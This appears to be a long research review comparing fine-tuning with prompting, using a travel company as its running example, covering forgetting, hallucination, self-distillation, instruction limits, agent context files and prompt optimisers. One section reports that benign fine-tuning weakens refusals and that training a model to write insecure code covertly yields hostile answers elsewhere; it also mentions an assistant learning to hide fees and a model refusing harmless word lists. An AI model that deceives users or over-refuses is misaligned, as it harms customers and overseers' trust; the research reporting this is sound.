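Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in newer Qwen and Llama models. They trained a model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% early in training and then fell to 78%. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

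They also questioned the popular explanation that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to guess. If that were the cause, any unfamiliar fact should do similar harm. They invented places and taught a model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak after a million new places with realistic names, but at most 4 points after a million with codes.

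Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. The network represents each place name as a vector, and learning a new fact changes the scores of possible answers for an old place by approximately

η × a × ρ

where η is the learning rate, a depends on the answers, and ρ measures the overlap between the two names' vectors. Because "Bergadena" has a vector similar to Milan's, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece. A random code has less overlap, so the push mostly misses Milan. In a further test with 10,000 places, forgetting rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the researchers made the names more like those of real cities. The account predicts which new facts will do more damage, but not exactly how much. A travel company's training data would be full of names that resemble places the model already knows.

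Training only the attention layers prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. That may suit a company that wants to teach a format and leave facts to retrieval. To teach facts as well, the team saved a copy of the model early in training and penalised later departures from the copy's predictions. This cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights helped much less. When the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, the penalty on predictions cut the drop in factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the answers less helpful.

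Guessing may still cause other errors. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the replies in a public instruction dataset into single claims and questioned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model about each factual one. The model failed to recall about a fifth of the factual claims consistently, so they rewrote the replies without those claims. They trained one copy of the model on the original replies and another on the edited ones, and asked both for 500 short biographies.

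| Result | Original replies | Edited replies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that the evidence supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals to answer | 4 | 252 |

The second model was more reliable when it answered, but it gave readers only half as many true facts. These results are compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues, who measured the loss of facts a model used to know. The biographies also covered people the model may never have known much about. A travel company would probably want its model to refuse more often on visa rules and less often when a customer wants ideas for a day in Lisbon.

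### How much general ability fine-tuning can cost

Supervised fine-tuning can also damage abilities that have little to do with the new material. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer chemistry questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 32.1% to 66.2%. Its average on six general benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 53.4%, with the largest drop, from 74.3% to 35.3%, on a test of following precise instructions. A company that tested only the new task could easily miss such a loss and later find that its system prompt no longer worked as well.

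Some tasks need the new skill and the old one in the same reply. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. One of its tests combines mathematics problems with rules about the form of the answer, such as using only lowercase letters, and a model fails if it solves the problem but ignores the rule. Continued pretraining on code or mathematics seems to do less damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found that it caused low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models. However, a manual review of errors again showed that the models followed constraints and formats less faithfully.

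The size of the loss depends partly on the training settings. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that a lower learning rate reduces the damage, and that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to later changes. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the starting model had written. With a low learning rate, the model forgot less, but even after ten passes through the data it was less accurate on the new task than a model trained at a higher rate.

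Another remedy is replay, which mixes older or general material into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows mathematically why this helps supervised fine-tuning. In its simplified setting, a model divides its probability between old and new behaviour. If the training data contain only new behaviour, the loss is lowest when the model abandons the old behaviour entirely. If 10% of the data show the old behaviour, the loss is lowest when the model gives it 10% of the probability. In experiments with LoRA, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay with a small penalty for moving away from the base model. The combination reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new material as well as with standard fine-tuning.

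### Why practice on a model's own replies does less damage

Reinforcement fine-tuning often preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does, even without replay or an explicit penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) attribute this to the smaller change it makes to the model's probabilities on the new task.

Suppose a model answers a customer's question with reply X 30% of the time, reply Y 10% of the time and a wrong reply 60% of the time, and that X and Y are equally good. In the simplest case, reinforcement fine-tuning eliminates the wrong reply and keeps X and Y in proportion, so they end at 75% and 25%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model is then

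0.75 × log(0.75 / 0.30) + 0.25 × log(0.25 / 0.10) = log 2.5 ≈ 0.92

Now suppose the company trains on written examples that all happen to use Y. A model that fits them perfectly gives Y 100% of the time, and its divergence from the original model is log(1 / 0.10), or 2.30. Both trained models are always right, but the second has changed much more.

No model that always gives a good reply can have a divergence below 0.92. For any such model p,

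D(p ‖ p₀) = D(p ‖ g) − log P₀(good)

where g is the base model's distribution rescaled to the good replies, and P₀(good) is the base model's chance of giving a good reply, here 0.40. The first term is never negative and is zero only if X and Y keep their original proportions. The second is always 0.92. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest correct solution that the model can represent. Supervised fine-tuning goes wherever the examples lead.

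They tested the idea on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with dozens of training runs on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement fine-tuning improved the new skill and left scores on older benchmarks nearly unchanged, whereas those scores fell substantially when supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill. Divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network that the team could study more thoroughly. In that network, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%.

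The small network also allowed a more direct test. It had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same kind, so each image had several correct labels. The team worked out which of these labels would require the smallest divergence and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning need not cause heavy forgetting if the examples stay close to what the model would already produce.

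Chen and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In most of their comparisons, removing the explicit penalty for moving away from the base model made little difference. They got part of the benefit more efficiently through supervised fine-tuning on replies that the model wrote afresh at the start of each pass through the data. Generating replies only once, before training, was not enough.

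Divergence does not fully explain forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater divergence was associated with more forgetting on one set of new facts, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on a set of biomedical questions. Each comparison covered only six models, so these correlations are uncertain. Reinforcement learning also causes some losses. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked models' performance on individual mathematics and coding problems during training and found that they got worse at some problems and did not recover, although replay reduced the losses.

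### Turning examples into practice

Many companies have good examples but no reliable way to score replies. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues developed self-distillation fine-tuning for this situation. It uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the customer's request and writes a reply. The teacher is given the same request plus an expert's reply, and it computes probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's reply. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student gradually learns to produce, without the example, the kind of reply it could already produce with one, and it trains on its own text, including its mistakes.

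The method relies on the teacher staying close to the base model. On the tool-use task, the teacher diverged from the base model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. The teacher also solved every problem, but its prompt contained a correct solution.

In that task, the model reads a description of a software tool and a user's request, and must write the correct command. The table gives accuracy on this and two other tasks for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Before training, the model averaged 65.5% on the general benchmarks.

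| Task | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation | General average after supervised fine-tuning | General average after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation also narrowed the gap with retrieval on the 2025 disasters. The model got every detail right on 89% of the direct questions and answered 98% of the indirect ones correctly. It kept its advantage on the three tasks above when each model had up to 128 attempts at a problem, which suggests it had gained some ability, not just consistency. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, predicts little difference between the two methods on a single task, so the higher scores on new tasks may depend on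 conditions outside its assumptions.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that writes out its reasoning and trained it on medical answers that included no reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, the model kept most of its reasoning and its accuracy rose to 43.7%. The travel agents' old chats also contain answers without the thinking behind them, so training a reasoning model to imitate them directly might make it worse at planning a complicated trip.

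Self-distillation needs a model that learns well from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text, and it was hard to use the method to turn a model that answered directly into one that reasons. Thinking Machines Lab now offers self-distillation as a ready-made recipe on its training service. The tool-use chart in its announcement repeats the researchers' figures rather than reporting a second test.

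### Putting specialised text into pretraining

Fine-tuning on a small collection of text also risks overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and gets worse on new examples of the same kind. Mixing the collection into pretraining can reduce this risk. Researchers tested this with collections of about 300 million tokens each on chemistry, mathematical proofs and written music. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, up to 5% of those tokens came from a specialised collection, so the model saw that collection as many as 33 times. In others, all the pretraining text was general. They then fine-tuned each model on the specialised collection and stopped when its loss on unseen specialised text was lowest.

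Models given the specialised text early finished with a lower loss on all three subjects and forgot less general text. The gains were largest where the material was least like ordinary web pages. On music, early mixing reached the same loss with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained only on general text before fine-tuning. On chemistry, it closed 23% of the gap between the two sizes.

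Repetition did less harm during pretraining because general text surrounded the specialised examples. During fine-tuning, loss on unseen text began to rise after about five passes. Replaying general text as 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data slowed this overfitting, but helped less than mixing the specialised examples into pretraining.

Few companies could use this approach. With collections of 3 million or 30 million tokens, early mixing could do more harm than good in long pretraining runs, and the replies in the travel company's 5,000 chats total only about 2.5 million tokens. The researchers also estimate that pretraining a specialised 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper than fine-tuning and running a 3-billion-parameter one only after about a trillion tokens of use. At 10,000 calls a day and 3,500 tokens per call, the travel company would take 78 years to use that many. The larger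 model was also a weak comparison, since it was trained on only 200 billion tokens, while the Olmo 3 models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion. Early mixing makes more sense for a model developer, or for a company with a very large private archive and heavy traffic.

### Changes in conduct outside the task

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used public set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful test requests that drew a clearly harmful answer rose from under 6% to over 30%, and for a small Llama 2 chat model it rose from under 1% to about 16%. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data reduced the damage but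 did not eliminate it.

Because of such findings, Chen and colleagues included two safety tests when they measured forgetting. Reinforcement fine-tuning caused smaller losses on average across all their tests, but an average can obscure a drop in refusals when mathematics scores stay stable. A company that fine-tunes a model on friendly travel chats should therefore test the model's refusals separately.

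Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, so the code alone can't explain the change. Marks and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to write in the character of someone who would deceive a user in this way.

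The damage may be easier to repair than to predict. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. It is less clear how often ordinary fine-tuning causes the problem. Betley and colleagues chose the questions behind the 20% figure partly because they brought out the behaviour. Rates were lower on a broader set of questions, and the effect varied between models. Their training data also consisted entirely of bad examples, whereas a travel company's chats might include only a few in which an agent hid a fee. The company still has good reason to remove those chats, because the assistant could learn to hide fees from them.

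## Experiments that vary how much the instructions say

A company that wants to avoid the side effects of fine-tuning can instead try to improve its instructions by stating more requirements. In experiments, this helps with requirements that the model would otherwise miss, but models also fail to follow more rules as the list grows. Extra text can also raise costs without improving the work.

### Leaving requirements out

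Yang and colleagues measured what happens when a prompt omits a requirement. Their main tasks were giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. For each task, they kept 20 requirements that at least one of three annotators thought important. Each prompt stated ten of them. The team rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in the same number of prompts, which let them compare outputs with and without each one.

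The experiments used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which date from 2024 and early 2025. When the instructions left out a requirement, the share of outputs that met it fell by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met the unstated requirement almost every time, most often when it concerned format.

Developers seem to be poor judges of what they need to include in a prompt. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt left them out, which means much of that text may have been redundant.

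But models meet unstated requirements less dependably than stated ones. When a prompt left a requirement out, the results varied more than twice as much with the rest of the prompt's content. Yang and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, and found that performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20% after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, moving from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A travel company whose assistant mentions visas without being told to should therefore keep testing that it does, even if the company leaves the instruction out of the prompt.

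### Stating many requirements at once

Stating every requirement creates a different problem, because models meet requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt contained one requirement, outputs met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

These averages understate the problem for a customer, who needs one reply that meets every requirement. If each requirement holds with probability a and failures are independent, then

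P(all 19 hold) = a¹⁹

This gives 78% when a is 0.987, but under 5% when a is 0.85 and about 1% when a is 0.797.

Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easier to skim and following other rules about its format. Others were followed less often for no obvious reason. For example, Llama became 63.9% less likely to mention transport options when the prompt contained many other requirements.

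*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested whether failures to follow different rules are independent. Fifteen models wrote short texts that had to follow between 1 and 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and a program checked each rule. Whether a model broke one rule only weakly predicted whether it would break another (the average correlation was 0.067). GPT-5.5 did best, but once there were seven rules, it followed all of them less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models reached it at three or fewer.

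The multiplication can still give a misleading estimate if it starts from an average over several models. With eight rules, the 15 models together met 40.7% of the individual rules, and raising 0.407 to the eighth power predicts that they would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time. They did so in 5.7% of cases, because the average combines strong models that often meet every rule with weak ones that almost never do. Vasileva also found that failures cluster more in some models than in others. The 5% estimate for GPT-4o is therefore rough.

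Asking the models to plan before writing did not help. Letting them correct their own text, or taking the best of five attempts, helped them follow only one or two more rules. However, these rules, such as writing a paragraph without the letter "e", were harder than most of a travel company's requirements. The models met even a single rule only about 71% of the time.

### Why newer models can follow 5,000 instructions or fail at seven

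Results are very different when the instructions are easy. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks a model to write a business report that includes every word on a list of up to 500. With 500 words on the list, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

That limit rose quickly. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, describes repeating the test in May 2026. Its results for three of the older models were similar to the originals. The newer models did so well at 500 words that Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000.

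Some failures had little to do with losing track of the list. Claude refused some requests because the random words included combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

GPT-5.5 could include thousands of required words but struggled with seven of Vasileva's rules, partly because the tasks differ. A model only has to write a required word once, but it has to follow a ban on a letter in every word until the end. The scoring also differs. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words is missing 50, so it would fail a test that required them all. Arize acknowledges that its result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long prompt.

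In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the text a rule covers. They asked models to write documents and attached rules either to particular sections or to the whole document. A rule might require writing in German or using a certain word three times. Many rules specified content, so a model could not score well with a neat but empty document. The table shows average scores out of 1.

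| Model | Rules for particular sections | Rules for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did worse with rules for the whole document, although those tasks contained far fewer rules. GPT-5 nano, a small model, showed the opposite pattern, and its performance fell more as the number of rules grew. The whole-document tasks also lacked an outline, which may explain part of the gap. Another language model judged whether the text followed the rules about content, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with people's, so small differences between models mean little. Still, a travel company could reasonably ask for a section on entry rules and attach the visa requirement to it, instead of adding it to a long list of rules for the whole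 reply.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a study that varied both the number of rules and their presentation. At 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, whatever the rules' format and whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message. Kutomanov also describes an experiment in which the result depended heavily on the scoring method. With ten instructions, a language model judged that 65.7% of answers met all of them, while a program found that only 21.3% did. A company that uses a model to check its prompt should compare some of the model's verdicts with a person's.

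### Where to put a rule

A rule's position in a list can also affect whether a model follows it, but results differ between experiments. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models followed rules at the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. Vasileva shuffled the order and found almost no effect.

Repeating a rule does not always help either. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), moving a rule within a technical document raised compliance from 23% to 42%, but stating it in both places worked less well than stating it only in the better place. Only one of the two models in that test responded to the rule's position, and the other hardly ever followed the rule. But Kutomanov cites an experiment in which repeating instructions at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90% or more. The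 travel company would have to test whether repeating its visa rule helps on its own model.

### Instructions with more than one reading

A short prompt can also fail because it doesn't make the task clear. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts with ones that named the task and the possible answers, testing ten wordings of each kind on open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

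On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% between differently worded minimal prompts, but by 2% to 3% between differently worded full instructions. Full instructions raised average accuracy by only about 3%, so their main benefit was more predictable results. Researchers often report that models are oddly sensitive to wording, and these results suggest that some of this sensitivity comes from prompts that barely describe the task.

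Full instructions sometimes made results worse. On a news-sorting task, they lowered accuracy for every model when the researchers took the most probable label as the answer. Some of these models had only been pretrained, so they had little training in following instructions. Adding two examples for each label gave the most consistent improvement with either kind of prompt.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that developers often can't detect an ambiguous instruction by running it several times and checking whether the answers differ. They gave three coding models 378 small programming tasks, along with versions of them that other researchers had rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They collected ten programs per task and compared what the programs did.

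One of the original tasks is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests accepted only the largest whole number. In at least 10% of the original tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. In the rewritten tasks, this happened 23% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the type of flaw.

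Some of these errors are not the model's fault, because a vague task may have several sensible readings and the tests accept only the one the original author intended. But users also want the reading they had in mind, and agreement among ten answers does not show that the model has found it.

Clarifying questions helped only when the model's programs disagreed. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question if its programs behaved differently, and another model answered as the user. On the ambiguous tasks, its success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still below its 75.8% on the original descriptions. In 23.0% of the ambiguous tasks, it gave a wrong program without asking a question. Generating more programs would expose more alternative readings, but it would take about 300 programs per task to be 95% sure that the chance of a different reading is below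 1%.

Adding examples may be an easier remedy. A second set of tasks included sample inputs and outputs, and removing detail from those descriptions lowered Claude's success rate only from 92.9% to 87.9%. On the first set, making the descriptions ambiguous lowered it from 79.7% to 44.0%. The two sets differ in other ways, but a sample can clarify what the description leaves unclear.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

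Users often supply missing details later in the conversation, but models may not use them well. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tested this by splitting complete requests into pieces. One request asked how long it would take a boy to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would be before the boy was ready, then gave each fact in a separate message.

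Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower when the request was split across several messages. Putting all the pieces in one bulleted message brought scores back to 95.1% of the original level, so the models could use the reworded information when they received it together.

The models became much less consistent. For each request, the researchers compared a model's best results over ten conversations with its worst. The best results fell by 16% on average, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled. Models often gave a complete answer too early by assuming the missing details, then relied on that answer even after the user had supplied them. Making the models' output less random helped little.

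Restating the user's requirements helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with complete requests and 59.1% with split ones. A final message that repeated everything raised the split-request average to 76.6%. Software can't identify the last message of a real conversation in advance, so the researchers also tried repeating all earlier details at every turn, which gave 65.3%.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may recover better. However, Kutomanov describes a 2026 test of 50-turn conversations in which compliance with even a single lasting rule fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last, and by more than 38% with several rules. If a customer mentions a nut allergy at the start and a change of city ten messages later, the travel company's software could put both in a short summary before the model writes the final itinerary.

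### Standing instructions for coding agents

Coding agents, which use a model to read files, edit code and run commands, often receive long instructions that apply to every task. Many software projects keep these in a file called AGENTS.md, which may describe the project's layout, coding conventions and commands for running tests.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones, whose developers had already written instruction files. The researchers also had each agent write its own file, using the method the agent's maker recommends.

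| Who wrote the file | Effect on tasks solved | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| The agent, for less familiar projects | −2% | +23% |
| Developers, for less familiar projects | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was large enough to rule out chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own, however.

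The agents did follow the instructions. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. But project overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner, probably because the agents could already find it by searching.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out files that agents write and limiting developers' files to instructions that the agent needs and can't get from the project's other documents. They measured success by whether the code passed its tests. A file that makes an agent follow a company's naming rules could be worth the cost even if it doesn't raise the pass rate.

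*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with newer models, using tasks from three projects. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 53.3% of its tasks without the file and 55.6% with it. Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, the experiment would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it adds little to the statistical case against the files.

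Khatri's examination of the failures is more informative. When an agent almost succeeded, it had usually made a design or programming error that no fact in the file would have prevented. In one project, however, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 23% sooner. That result comes from only five tasks, but it fits the larger study's advice to include facts that would take the agent a lot of work to discover.

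### Skills that supply a procedure

Skill files have produced much larger gains than project files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task came with skills that people had selected, which contained instructions and sometimes scripts or templates. Across 18 combinations of a model and agent software, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

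Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that are rare in pretraining data. This may also explain why project files add so little, since coding agents have already had a lot of practice with software. Small sets of skills did better than exhaustive ones.

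Agents did not benefit from writing their own skills. In a test of three combinations, self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills, while the selected skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the agent never found the skill files it had written. Writing them also took effort away from the task, and some of the files contained confidently stated errors.

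The average gain from selected skills probably overstates what a company should expect. While building the test, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. This makes the test better at comparing agents but biases it toward tasks where skills help. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which proposes a design for further tests, points out that most of the evidence comes from skills chosen for the task. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose from whatever skills its owner has installed.

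### Telling the model it is an expert

Many prompts begin by telling the model that it is an expert, such as a travel agent with 20 years of experience. This may suggest a tone, but it supplies none of the agent's knowledge. In research first published in 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona did not improve accuracy. The best persona varied from question to question, and methods for predicting it often did no better than picking at random.

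Researchers at the Wharton School reached a similar conclusion in late 2025 with newer models and difficult academic questions. Expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered it. Both experiments used questions with fixed answers, so they do not show whether a persona improves the style of an itinerary. The travel company would do more for accuracy about visas by supplying the current entry rules than by adding a persona.

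### Letting a program improve the prompt

A prompt optimiser's search usually works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on a set of training requests and score the outputs.
2. Have a language model propose new prompts, using the earlier prompts and their scores.
3. Score the new prompts on the same requests and keep the best.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then test the winner on fresh requests.

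Yang and colleagues applied several optimisers to prompts that stated 19 requirements, using Llama 3.3 70B. OpenAI's optimiser rewrote the prompt once without running it. COPRO, from the open-source toolkit DSPy, searched through nine prompts and scored outputs from 1 to 10 for how well they followed the prompt. The researchers also built a version of COPRO that used a separate checker for each requirement, and a Bayesian optimiser that chose which requirements to state. The table shows the average share of requirements met, including those that the prompt did not state.

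| Prompt | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO with a checker for each requirement | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian optimiser | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

The two standard optimisers did not consistently improve results, and both made travel advice slightly worse. OpenAI's optimiser also made the travel prompt about four times as long. Adding a checker for each requirement raised COPRO's average gain to 5.8 points, apparently because the search received more precise feedback. But even the best travel prompt was less than one point better than the original, which is too small a difference for a company to rely on.

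The Bayesian optimiser treats each requirement as a switch that is either on or off. Twenty switches allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, far too many to test. The optimiser therefore divides the prompts it has tried into a better group and a worse group, and favours settings that are more common in the better one. In simplified form, it looks for the combination r with the highest ratio

(probability of r in the better group) / (probability of r in the worse group)

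Suppose the company has tried six prompts. The two better ones both state the visa rule, and so does one of the four worse ones. Adding one imaginary prompt with the rule and one without it to each group, to avoid probabilities of zero, gives an estimated probability of stating the rule of 3/4 for the better prompts and 2/6 for the worse ones. The ratio for stating the rule is 2.25, compared with 0.375 for omitting it, so the next prompt will probably include it. A rule that the model follows without being told will have a ratio near 1, and the search may drop it.

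This method improved accuracy by 3.8 points on average and, by Yang and colleagues' count, shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. It dropped 77.0% of the format requirements, the kind that models most often meet without being told to. The search maximised an unweighted average over all requirements, so a company that uses it should give serious ones more weight or keep them in every prompt.

GEPA, an optimiser introduced in 2025, uses the written record of an attempt as well as its score. It asks a language model to read the record, including error messages and the grader's comments, work out what went wrong and revise the prompt. It also keeps several prompts that each do best on some of the training examples, to avoid settling on one approach too early.

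GEPA's developers compared it with reinforcement fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GEPA scored higher on average, led by up to about 20 points on one task, and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. It may have needed fewer because the written record it learns from carries more information than a single score. The comparison used a small model and one training budget, so a different base model or longer training could change the result. Both methods also need a grader that recognises good output, so a company that hasn't built one for its visa note can't use either method to improve the note.

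## Experiments in which people write the prompts or judge the results

Customers write their own prompts, judge the replies partly by taste, and then act on them, whereas benchmarks use fixed prompts and score the answers against a key or a list of rules. Researchers who study how customers use a model have to recruit people, which takes time, so most published results come from models that are now at least a year old.

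### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Literary style is a good way to compare fine-tuning with instructions because no list of requirements fully describes it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers, which contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should cover.

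The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's complete works, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They trained the copy to turn each description back into the author's words. They left the original passages on which the test was based out of the training data.

Two groups of readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and chose between them. The groups were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

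| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The paper's main figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is

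[p / (1 − p)]²

The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style therefore means that they chose the fine-tuned model 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The percentages for the prompted models in the table come from solving this formula for p.

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict on style. They also preferred the quality of the fine-tuned models' writing, but by a much smaller margin, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. The general readers already liked the prompted models' writing slightly better than the human writers', so fine-tuning changed their judgments less. They also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. A travel company's customers may resemble the general readers, in which case a good prompt could satisfy them even if the company's copywriters disliked the result.

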